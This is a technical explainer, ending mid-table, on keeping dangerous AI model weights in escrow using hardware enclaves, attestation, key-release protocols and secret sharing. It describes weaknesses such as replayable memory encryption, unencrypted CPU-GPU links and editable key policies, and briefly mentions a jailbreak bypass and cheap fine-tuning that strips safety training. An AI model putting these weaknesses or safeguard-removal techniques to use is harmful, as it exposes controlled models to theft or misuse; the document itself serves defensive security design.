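# Secure enclaves for holding AI capabilities in escrow: design, trust assumptions and limits

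## What does it mean to hold an AI capability in escrow?

An AI capability is in escrow when a model that has it stays unusable until someone other than the model's holder agrees to release it. Suppose a developer trains a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in power grid software. The developer encrypts the model and destroys every readable copy. The encrypted files can be kept on ordinary storage because nobody can run them without decrypting them. An outside body, the release authority, controls the decryption key, and anyone who wants to use the model, including the developer, has to apply to that body. If it agrees, the key goes only to a sealed region of an approved machine's hardware, which the machine's operator should be unable to read. The model runs inside that region and sends out its answers, while the key and the decrypted model stay inside.

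The developer encrypts the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Encryption scrambles the weights with a key, a random number without which the scrambled files are useless. The developer can therefore protect terabytes of weights by guarding a key of a few dozen bytes. A machine still has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge the existing methods for computing on encrypted numbers too immature for models of this size.

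The sealed region that does the decrypting is called an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor keeps other programs out of it, even the operating system, partly by encrypting its memory. The processor also disables the debugging tools that an administrator could otherwise use to watch the program run.

A distant key-holder cannot see any of this. It receives messages over a network, where any computer can pose as an enclave. Hashes and digital signatures, two older cryptographic tools, address this problem. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and there is no practical way to construct a different file that matches it. A digital signature is a number that only the owner of a private key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the corresponding public key can check. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security,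 uses both in its format for signing models, which lists a hash for every file and puts one signature over the whole list. An attestation applies the same method to a running program. The hardware hashes the software in the enclave and signs a report of this hash, called the measurement, with a key rooted in the chip.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, release begins when the enclave opens a secure connection to a key service, which stores the decryption key, and sends its attestation. The attestation includes a fresh public key whose private half exists only in that enclave. The key service verifies the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with the fresh public key and sends it back. The host machine carries this message but cannot read it. The enclave then recovers the decryption key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

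None of these steps is unique to escrow. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes much the same sequence for companies that want to run a valuable model on someone else's hardware. In that case, the model provider both encrypts the model and writes the rules for releasing the key. The arrangement becomes escrow when the provider hands control of those rules, or at least a veto over them, to another party.

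### What a release grants

"Release" can mean several kinds of permission, with very different consequences. The narrowest is permission to run the model inside the enclave for a limited time, say two weeks of testing by a government institute. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), a study of enforcement hardware for AI chips, includes among its policy options a requirement to hold a non-expired licence for computations of a certain size, and an escrow could license a single model in the same way. Once the licence expires, the key service refuses the next request. But it cannot take back a key it has already sent, so the software in the enclave has to erase the key and stop at the deadline, and the release authority should approve only software that does so.

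A release can also extend an existing permission to more users or more machines. The weights remain in enclaves, but adding machines gives attackers more targets, and adding users increases the risk that someone will misuse the answers. Such permission can later be narrowed. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by disabling both for every customer, according to a company statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. The models later returned. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that a new filter blocked the bypass technique behind the order in over 99% of cases. This was not escrow, because Anthropic controlled access itself and was obeying a legal order, but it shows that use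 of a hosted model can stop at short notice and resume on new terms.

If the weights are exported, the recipient gets the decrypted numbers and, as Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, can run and adapt the model without further dependence on a central provider. Copies cost almost nothing, and nobody can verify that all of them have been deleted. Export is the only one of the three grants that is irreversible by nature. The other two can still cause harm that outlasts them, since an attack program the model wrote before the licence expired still works afterwards. A successful attack on the enclave would also turn a two-week permission into an unapproved export.

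### What can go into escrow

Holding a whole model in escrow is the simplest option, but it also sacrifices the most, because it locks up everything useful the model can do along with the one dangerous skill.

Developers already divide their models more finely than that. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned (trained further on selected material) to refuse less and do more in security work. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers can use it. Anthropic similarly offers one model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In both cases the developer decides who qualifies. An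 escrow could give that decision to an outside body and lock only the less restricted version behind its key.

Holding back the unrestricted version of a model achieves little if the restricted version's weights are in circulation, because safeguards that come from training are cheap to remove. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a commercial model's safety training with ten adversarial training examples, for under $0.20. The restricted version's weights therefore need almost as much protection as the version in escrow, even if users can query the restricted version without permission.

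A more attractive idea is to confine the dangerous skill to a removable part of the model and hold only that part in escrow. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed work on this idea. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to every layer of a language model, one for each sensitive subject. The virology module, for example, learns from every batch of virology text, while the shared part of the network learns from only a proportion of those batches (about half in the main experiment). Each layer adds together the outputs of the shared part and whichever modules are on, so deleting a module removes most of the model's knowledge of its subject. The main experiment used a model of 800 million parameters with modules of about 49 million parameters each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp,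 which stood in for specialised code. Because each of the four modules could be on or off, one training run gave 16 possible configurations.

Removing a skill worked about as well as never training the model on the subject. It also held up much better than "unlearning" the skill after training when the researchers tried to restore it with another half a million tokens of text on the subject. But when only half of the training data was labelled, a model without the relevant modules still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, while a model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with substantially more data or computing power to recover part of a removed skill, as also happens with filtered models.

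This evidence is thin support for escrow. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, the tests measured text prediction rather than performance on dangerous tasks, and some skills may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary, and the company has not used GRAM in any production model. Switching a module off is also different from putting it under an outsider's key. If only the module ran in an enclave and the shared part ran in the open, the host operator would see the module's inputs and outputs at every layer and could try to train an imitation from them. Running the whole model in the enclave whenever the module is on is safer, but it gives up some of the convenience of holding a small part.

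Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, keep the skill in one shared set of weights and turn down parts of the network for particular users. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model had 84 such controls, each with ten levels. The suppression of hazardous knowledge fell by half or more on test questions not used to choose the settings, and for cybersecurity the effect reversed. The gating does not withstand changes to the weights, so they only allow users to send queries. A release authority could approve such settings for each user, but the skill has no separate part to lock away, so all the weights would have to stay in the enclave.

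### Whom the escrow should stop

A thief who copies the stored files can't use them without the key, so the thief has to attack the key service or a running enclave. The host operator, who runs the machine containing the enclave, is in a much stronger position because it controls the operating system and often the building. Protection against the host lets a developer rent a cloud company's computers without showing the company its model. Sometimes the host is also the customer. The Future of Life Institute, an NGO, and the startup Mithril Security built a demonstration in which an "AI custodian" leases a model to a borrower, who runs it on its own infrastructure without direct access to the weights.

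The developer will willingly guard against all of these, because the weights are its trade secret. Escrow in the full sense must also guard against the developer. A company may come under commercial pressure, change its leadership or judge a risk more lightly than outsiders would, and a lock gives no assurance against any of that if the company holds the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recognise this case in outline. They write that, for models that need RAND's two highest levels of security against theft, the owner may want the weights kept from their inception so that "they are not directly accessible even to the model owner itself".

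Escrow is demanding because the developer must have no power to change the key service's rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an intruder who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account could gain decryption rights with a simple policy edit. A developer that owns the account could make the same edit. The developer must also keep no readable copy of the model from training. It can destroy its copies after encryption, which outsiders have to take largely on trust, or train the model inside an enclave from the start, which is much harder to arrange. Even then, the training data, the code and the staff's experience remain outside the escrow, so a developer with enough computing power could train a similar model again.

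Some proposals deliberately stop short of this. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) discuss chips that encrypt weights during training, with an oversight body controlling the decryption keys. The laboratory can train and test its model on those chips but needs approval to deploy or transfer it. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that this does not prevent the laboratory itself from misusing the model. A stricter escrow would also require approval for internal use, so the laboratory would need an outsider's permission even to study its own model, including for safety research.

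### Older relatives and competing names

Software companies have long used escrow for nearly the opposite purpose. A supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent so that a customer can keep the product going if the supplier fails. AI Lawyer's *Source Code Escrow Agreement Template* lists the supplier's bankruptcy and its failure to maintain the software among the conditions for release. Escrow firms now sell the same service for AI. Codekeeper describes an arrangement between a depositor, a beneficiary and an agent, with model weights among the deposits. The customer in such a contract fears that release will come too late or not at all, whereas a safety escrow fails if release comes too early. The supplier also keeps and uses its own copy, which an escrow meant to restrict the developer cannot allow. Once the agent hands over the weights, the customer has them permanently.

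Hardware security modules are a closer analogy. These tamper-resistant devices store a cryptographic key and use it on request, for instance to sign a payment, without revealing it. A user whose access is revoked has no copy of the key to fall back on. An enclave escrow tries to protect model weights in the same way, so that people can query a model without being able to copy it. But a security module protects a few bytes and performs a small set of simple operations, while an enclave for a large model has to move terabytes through processors and accelerators at speed. A dangerous model's answers may also be what the escrow is meant to withhold, whereas a signature is safe to publish.

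"Escrow" is not a settled term for these arrangements. Al Ramiah and colleagues call their version "model locking", and "weight custody" is also in use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use "confidential inference", which describes the technique but doesn't specify who controls the key. The escrow company Escode sells "AI Escrow", meaning the deposit of weights and related material with a neutral third party. "Enclave" also has more than one meaning. It can mean a region inside a processor, but the "Weight Enclaves" of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) are air-gapped subnetworks, each within a single facility.

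## How does an enclave isolate a model and prove what it runs?

Before a model can answer a query, its weights must move from a disk into a server's main processor and memory, then across a link to an accelerator, the chip (usually a GPU) that does most of the arithmetic. Large models are split across several accelerators. The weights are encrypted on the disk, so the host operator can learn nothing by copying them. Once the enclave has the decryption key, the machine holds readable weights, and their secrecy depends on who the hardware keeps out at each point along this path.

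### The processor and its memory

A program called the hypervisor divides an ordinary server into virtual machines. It manages their memory and can therefore read it, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. An enclave prevents the hypervisor from reading this memory, but the hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single application, which developers have to write or adapt for SGX. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so ordinary software runs inside with little change. This kind of enclave is called a confidential virtual machine.

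This convenience enlarges the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Only one application and its libraries can read the weights in an SGX enclave, whereas a flaw in the operating system, the GPU driver or the software that serves the model could expose them in a confidential virtual machine. Operators of large models have little choice, because NVIDIA's GPU protection works only alongside a confidential virtual machine, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of that protection on the H100 GPU.

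A virtual machine needs page-ownership tables as well as encryption to protect it from a hostile hypervisor. The hypervisor controls which physical page of memory (usually 4 kilobytes) lies behind each address the virtual machine uses, so with encryption alone it could swap two pages or overwrite one without being able to read either. In SEV-SNP, the table has an entry for every physical page that records which virtual machine owns the page and the address it should have in that machine. When the hypervisor tries to write to a page that belongs to a confidential virtual machine, the processor checks the entry and blocks the write. The virtual machine must also accept each page before using it. If the hypervisor later moves the page, the acceptance lapses and the next access causes an error inside the virtual machine.

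TDX has a comparable table, which Intel software called the TDX module maintains in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter. SGX likewise records which enclave owns each protected page.

These tables restrict software, so the designs rely on encryption to protect against someone who taps the memory chips. The weights are unencrypted in the processor's registers and caches, and the memory controller encrypts them before they reach the memory chips. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, which no software can read. Someone probing the wires gets ciphertext but can still see which addresses the processor uses and when.

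### Why the encryption is deterministic

SEV-SNP, TDX and current versions of SGX all encrypt memory with AES-XTS, a method that *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) traces back to disk encryption. The memory controller derives a number T, the tweak, from the physical address of a 16-byte block. It combines the plaintext P with T, encrypts the result under the key K, and combines the output with T again:

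C = E_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or. Because of the tweak, the same data encrypts to different ciphertext at different addresses. But the formula doesn't change over time, so writing the same data twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext twice. An observer can therefore tell when a value returns to an earlier state. Someone able to write to the memory chips could also put back an old ciphertext, and the processor would decrypt it as if it were current. The scheme lacks freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written.

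The original SGX did have freshness. It gave every 64-byte block a version number that rose with each write, and it computed the ciphertext as

C = P ⊕ E_K(address ∥ version)

where ∥ joins two values together. Rewriting the same data therefore gave a new ciphertext. A message authentication code, a short checksum that requires a key, tied each block to its version. An attacker might still have restored an old block together with its old version number and checksum. To rule this out, SGX made the version numbers the leaves of a tree of hashes and kept the root of the tree on the chip, where nobody could replace it. A restored version number no longer matched the root.

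This protection takes both memory and time. *Secure Scattered Memory* describes a scheme in which each 64 bytes of data needs 8 bytes for its version number, so 512 GB of protected memory would need 64 GB for version numbers, plus space for the checksums and the tree. Checking the tree can also require extra memory accesses. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between security and these two overheads. AES-XTS avoids both, since it needs no counters and, as *SecDDR* (2022) notes, generates no additional memory requests. Intel gave up the tree and reports that the limit on enclave memory rose from 256 MB to 512 GB per processor socket. A large model would have far exceeded the original limit.

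Newer Intel processors can add a 28-bit integrity value to each 64-byte line of memory, according to a 2026 Intel document on memory protection. A random change to a line then has about a one in 268 million chance of going undetected. The check does not detect replayed data, because an old line passes if its old integrity value is restored with it. SEV-SNP has no such value and relies on its ownership table, which cannot stop changes made on the memory bus.

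Published descriptions disagree about how much protection this provides. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware detects replayed memory, whereas Intel says that AES-XTS encryption offers no integrity or anti-replay protection against physical attackers. NVIDIA's documents also differ. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) set the goal of preventing interposers, small circuit boards that tap the traffic on a bus, from leaking data from memory, but NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks among the threats the design does not protect against. A release authority should assume the weaker protection, since researchers have already exploited both the encryption's determinism and its lack of replay protection.

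### Attestation step by step

A release authority also needs to tell a real enclave from an imitation. Gu and colleagues traced how an H100 proves its identity, and Intel's and AMD's processors follow the same general pattern.

The proof starts with a private device identity key, unique to each chip, that NVIDIA burns in during manufacture. Only a security engine inside the chip can use this key. NVIDIA also signs a certificate confirming that the corresponding public key belongs to a genuine GPU.

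When the chip starts, code in read-only memory loads the firmware and verifies its signature. The chip then combines its secret with measurements of that firmware to derive an attestation key, which signs the reports. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, completing a chain of five certificates that starts with NVIDIA's root certificate. The chain's reliability depends on NVIDIA, so everyone has to trust the chip's vendor.

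Next comes the measurement of the software. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial memory. In TDX, later stages of the boot process can add to the record with the rule

M_new = H(M_old ∥ H(component))

where H is the hash function. Software can extend the record in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choosing. Malicious software that loads late therefore cannot erase the trace of what loaded before it, and anyone who wants the expected final value has to load the expected components in the expected order.

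The verifier also has to know that a report is recent, so it sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the hardware includes this number in the report. An attacker can't reuse a genuine report recorded earlier, because it contains a different nonce.

The hardware then signs the report with the attestation key. An H100's report contains 64 measurement records and information that identifies the driver and firmware versions.

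The verifier checks the evidence in several stages:

1. It checks the certificate chain against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.
3. It checks the signature on the report and the nonce.
4. It compares every measurement with the values it expects. A single mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

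NVIDIA publishes signed files with the expected measurements for its own drivers and firmware. It can't do the same for the software in the virtual machine, which differs from one customer to the next. A release authority would have to build or inspect the approved software itself and record the expected measurement.

The processor and the GPU issue separate reports. The software in the virtual machine can check the GPU's report itself, but then the release authority relies on that software to do it properly. Alternatively, a remote verifier can check both reports. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an NVIDIA service that does this before any model key enters the virtual machine. The check typically happens once, at startup.

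### From the processor to the accelerator

A processor's enclave does not automatically cover a GPU, which has its own cores and memory. One solution is to attach an unprotected accelerator to the enclave, either by using hardware to reserve the link to the accelerator for the enclave alone or by treating the whole virtual machine, accelerator included, as the enclave. The weights then cross the link unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that this approach "is not airtight", and that the accelerator would still need memory encryption, isolation and a way to disable its debugging features. The unencrypted link is a serious weakness for an escrow because a host operator could install an analyser that records the traffic between the processor and the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that such analysers are common in the industry.

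The alternative is an accelerator with its own protection. NVIDIA introduced this with its Hopper generation (including the H100) and kept it in Blackwell (including the B200 and B300). In confidential mode, the GPU reserves most of its memory as a protected region, and a firewall prevents the host from reading it and most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's register space with about 4.2 million reads, 99.78% returned zero. However, 1,042 fields still returned other values, and there is no public documentation of what most of the GPU's registers do.

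The GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the driver and the GPU agree on session keys, and the driver encrypts the weights and places them in a staging buffer that both can reach. The GPU then fetches the weights and decrypts them into its protected region. The host operator can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext and some unencrypted details about the commands. The operator can also estimate the size of a transfer from how long it takes. Both ends count the messages and reject any that arrive twice, which gives this link the freshness that main memory lacks.

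The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control access to their memory but do not encrypt it, because every calculation needs fast access to the weights and encryption would slow it too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) had reported that Blackwell would encrypt GPU memory, but *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a study of Blackwell hardware, also describes it as firewalled and unencrypted. Software in the virtual machine can use the GPU to read the weights. Someone who opened the chip's package and probed the memory inside could, in principle, read them too. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes it.

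Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two ways to deliver the weights to an accelerator that has its own protection. With a single enclave, the key service checks the accelerator's attestation and sends the key only to the accelerator, so the main processor passes along encrypted weights that it cannot decrypt. With two enclaves, the processor's enclave decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's GPUs use two enclaves, so an attacker who breaks the enclave on the Intel or AMD processor can take the whole model even if the GPU's protection is perfect. The single-enclave design would avoid this, but the accelerator would have to attest, receive keys and decrypt weights without relying on the processor.

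The processor's enclave would still hold the readable weights under a planned upgrade called trusted I/O, which would let an approved GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly over a link that encrypts its traffic in hardware. The upgrade is also not ready. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, and that the Linux kernel gained initial support for trusted I/O in February 2026. In June 2026, the system that Asad and Grunseid tested still did not ship with the necessary hardware and driver support.

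### Models spread over many GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU. A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, so a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs at least six B200s before counting the memory for users' queries. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips, which gives an attacker another place to listen.

On Hopper, one confidential virtual machine can use either a single GPU or all eight in a server. According to NVIDIA, NVLink traffic is unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode, although the attestation covers the GPUs and the switches between them. An operator who could tap those connections might therefore read the data passing between GPUs. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic and supports up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine.

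The eight-GPU mode works in practice. Asad and Grunseid trained and ran models on eight B200s in confidential mode. On the newer B300, Yin and Wang ran two GPUs together in one confidential virtual machine and measured a transfer rate of 510 GB per second between the GPUs. They also ran two such virtual machines side by side, and each could detect only its own GPUs. A fault in the host's software kept them from testing computation on all eight GPUs.

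They also found that attestation on the B300 does not cover the software that sets up the switches between GPUs. The host operator runs this software, and a customer cannot verify it, its configuration or the routes it has programmed. NVLink encryption should make wrongly routed traffic unreadable, but a release authority would have no proof that the routes were correct.

Some models do not fit on eight GPUs. Eight B200s hold about 1.5 trillion weights at one byte each, with no room left for queries, while the largest models have a few trillion. Storing each weight in half a byte roughly doubles the capacity. Models too large even for that have to be spread over several machines, and confidential mode blocks the direct transfers that GPUs in different machines normally use. Data has to go through both machines' processors and the encrypted staging buffers instead. Asad and Grunseid did not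 measure how much this slows a model down.

NVIDIA's next generation is meant to remove the limit. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. VentureBeat reported that NVIDIA announced the system at the CES trade show in 2026. The measurements by Asad and Grunseid and by Yin and Wang cover at most eight GPUs in one machine, so they provide little evidence of how well protection works across a rack.

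### The cost in performance

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 GPU at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between chips, and it varies widely with the software.

| GPU | Workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | One GPU, adapted software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
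| B200 | One GPU, unadapted software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Text generation, default settings | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | 397-billion-parameter model, adapted software | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |

All of these figures come from companies with an interest in confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, Yin and Wang work at Phala, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Yin and Wang's headline numbers also each come from a single run. But they published the large losses along with the remedies, and both papers attribute most of the overhead on a single GPU to the encrypted path between processor and GPU.

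Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, the work took 2.41 times as long. When they bundled the commands so that the GPU could run them all at once, it took only 1.04 times as long. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss on one B300 workload by turning off a scheduling feature that speeds up the software on unprotected GPUs. The encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, it reduced bandwidth by about 10% when GPUs combined their results, which is why the eight-GPU configuration lost more than the four-GPU one. The encryption also matters more when answers are short. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs was about 14%.

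The H100 shows a somewhat similar pattern. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput, but the larger of its two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests with protection than without it.

Loading a model can be much slower. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model on a confidential B300 with the standard software. Their own loader, which sends data over several encrypted channels at once, reduced this to 8.4 seconds. Even 287 seconds would hardly matter for an escrow that loads a model once for a two-week test. A release authority might also accept a 30% loss of throughput for a dangerous model with few users.

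If the developer must never hold a readable copy of the weights, training also has to happen inside enclaves, and the performance loss matters more. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10–13% for training on eight B200s, and 24% in one configuration that used 8-bit numbers. Developers train their largest models on thousands of GPUs across many machines, which requires the direct transfers that confidential mode blocks. An eight-GPU server might be enough to fine-tune a model while keeping the resulting weights secret from its developer, but nobody has shown that today's enclaves could support training a frontier model from scratch.

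## How is a release authorised?

Attestation shows a key-holder which program is requesting the key. Someone must still decide whether that program may have the key, for what use and for how long, and a system of keys and signatures must carry out that decision.

### The key-release protocol

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic allows for envelope encryption, which uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, which stays in the key service, encrypts ("wraps") the data key. The wrapped data key can sit on ordinary storage next to the encrypted weights, because neither can be decrypted without the wrapping key.

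To start a release, the enclave copies in the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. It sends the wrapped key to the key service with its attestation, which includes a temporary public key. If the attestation's signature is valid and its measurement is on the approved list, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.

The signed attestation must include the temporary public key. Otherwise the host operator, which relays every message, could substitute its own public key and decrypt the data key.

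Commercial key services already work this way. The one run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, checks the attestation against conditions in the key's access policy and encrypts its reply with the public key from the attestation. AWS also logs the enclave's measurements with each request, so a release authority could look for requests that nobody had approved. But if the customer does not write a policy, AWS applies a default that gives the account that owns the key full access to it, including permission to decrypt. An escrow that used this default would not restrict the account's owner.

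A mistake in the key service's checks can defeat the whole protocol. If the service verifies signatures incorrectly, an attacker can replace the approved enclave with a malicious one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn about enclaves that start with debugging tools enabled. If such an enclave can obtain the key, an attacker can probably decrypt the weights outside any enclave too.

### Where the key service runs

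Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud company's own key service, in the developer's account, because it may already support checks on that company's enclaves. But whoever controls the account can edit the access policy. In their example, an intruder with a developer's AWS administrator account finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and gives themselves permission to decrypt them, without having to attack the enclave. The cloud company could also decrypt the weights, because it runs the service and could bypass the policy.

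A developer can avoid this by running its own key service on a separate machine, perhaps with another cloud company or in its own building. An intruder in the cloud account then has no policy to edit. But key requests then cross an outside network, and the developer has to build software that protects the key and checks attestations correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that both may be difficult to engineer.

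The key service can also run inside the enclave that runs the model. The enclave then generates the key itself and never sends it anywhere. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. Some current enclaves have no permanent storage of their own, so such an enclave would have to run continuously to keep the key in its encrypted memory. A power cut would destroy the key, and without a backup the model would be lost too.

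Pattern Labs and Anthropic make this comparison for a model owner who wants to keep control, but an escrow has different needs. A key service in the developer's account provides no escrow, because the developer can edit the policy. An enclave that keeps its own key can exclude both the developer and the cloud company, but it holds the complete key even during months when nobody has approved any use. A single flaw in the enclave could expose the model during that time.

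An escrow works best when the release authority hosts the key service on its own separate machine, but the developer may well object. If only software policies protect the key service, its host can decrypt the weights after obtaining the encrypted files, so the developer would be giving one outside body the means to take its model.

The key service does not always have to be online, wherever it runs. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping it offline by default and connecting it only when an enclave has to decrypt the weights. An enclave that loads a model once for a two-week test might need the key service for only a few minutes. While the service is offline, a thief with a stolen password cannot log in to it. The disadvantage is that someone has to bring the service back online whenever the enclave crashes or restarts.

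### Dividing the key

The release authority can divide the key among several holders so that nobody has the complete key. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks and 252 keys each, whereas Shamir's method requires only one number per person.

The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point. Suppose any two of three holders should be able to recover a secret number. The secret is the height of a line at x = 0, and each holder gets the height at another point. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. With the modulus 17, the secret 7 and a randomly chosen slope of 5, the line is

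f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 17)

The three shares are f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17, which leaves 0, and f(3) = 22, which leaves 5.

If the first and third holders cooperate, they have the points (1, 12) and (3, 5). The slope is (5 − 12) / (3 − 1) = −7/2. Modulo 17, −7 is the same as 10, so the slope is 10/2 = 5. The secret is the value at x = 0, which is 12 − 5 = 7.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power its holder has. Given the first holder's share, the slope would be 12 if the secret were 0, 11 if it were 1, and so on. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely.

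For a quorum of k, the line becomes a random polynomial of degree k − 1 with the secret as its constant term, and each of the n holders gets one of its values. In practice, the prime has to be larger than the key. Each share is about as long as the secret, so a 32-byte key has shares of about 32 bytes.

The holders can renew their shares without changing the secret. If the new line is 7 + 11x, the shares become 1, 12 and 6. A thief with the first holder's old share (12) and the third holder's new one (6) would calculate the secret as 15 instead of 7. A thief therefore has to collect k shares from the same issue. The holders can also remove someone by issuing new shares to everyone else and destroying those holders' old ones, which leaves the former holder's share useless.

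Some holders can have more than one share. Suppose a release needs six shares, the developer has three, and each of five outside bodies has one. The developer and any three of the outside bodies can then release the model, but the five outside bodies together cannot. This would meet the developer's objection that outsiders could take its model, while still preventing the developer from releasing it alone.

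The developer should not divide the key, because whoever does so sees all of it. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) describes a setup for digital-asset custody in which no single party knows the secret. Each holder chooses a random number and divides it among all the holders by Shamir's method. Each holder then adds up the shares they have received to get a share of the secret, which is the sum of all the random numbers. In an escrow, an enclave could instead generate the data key, encrypt the model, split the key among the holders and erase it.

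*EigenAI* (2026), a design for AI services whose results outsiders can verify, splits a key among several holders and uses enclaves to recombine it. The key protects users' requests and the model's answers, but the same steps would work for weights. Each holder's server verifies the enclave's attestation, checks that it is recent, and sends its share over an encrypted connection. The enclave combines the shares in memory, uses the key and then erases it. Because each holder does its own check, an attacker cannot bypass the quorum by taking over one shared gatekeeper, though a forged attestation might still pass every check.

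### Counting approvals instead

A release authority could instead keep the key whole in a hardware security module and have that device count signed approvals. The device could be set to send the key only to an approved enclave, so even a full quorum of corrupt signers could not extract it. But anyone who broke into the device would have the key. Splitting the key among several holders removes this single target, but a quorum of corrupt holders could reassemble the key on an ordinary computer and, if they also had the encrypted files, export the model. Restricting access to those files would give some protection.

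Porechna points out that an attacker who steals enough signing keys will satisfy any system that only counts signatures. The remedy in this design is a second check. The holders share two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, by Shamir's method. To approve an operation, each holder signs it and also calculates a share of

s = k₁x + k₂

where x is a hash of the operation's details. The device accepts the operation only if there are enough valid signatures and the shares of s are correct. The holders use each pair of secrets only once, because approving an operation reveals their shares of that pair. Stolen signing keys are then not enough, as long as the holders store the shares somewhere else. A holder who keeps both on one laptop gains little.

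### How many holders should have to agree

Suppose there are five holders and an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of them, by hacking, bribery or threats, independently of the others. With p = 0.1, the chance that at least k of the n holders are compromised is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. For three out of five, this comes to 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or about 0.86%.

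Suppose also that each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when a legitimate user needs the model. The last column of the table adds a 5% chance that the enclave itself is broken.

| Holders who must agree | Wrongful release | Blocked release | Wrongful release or broken enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
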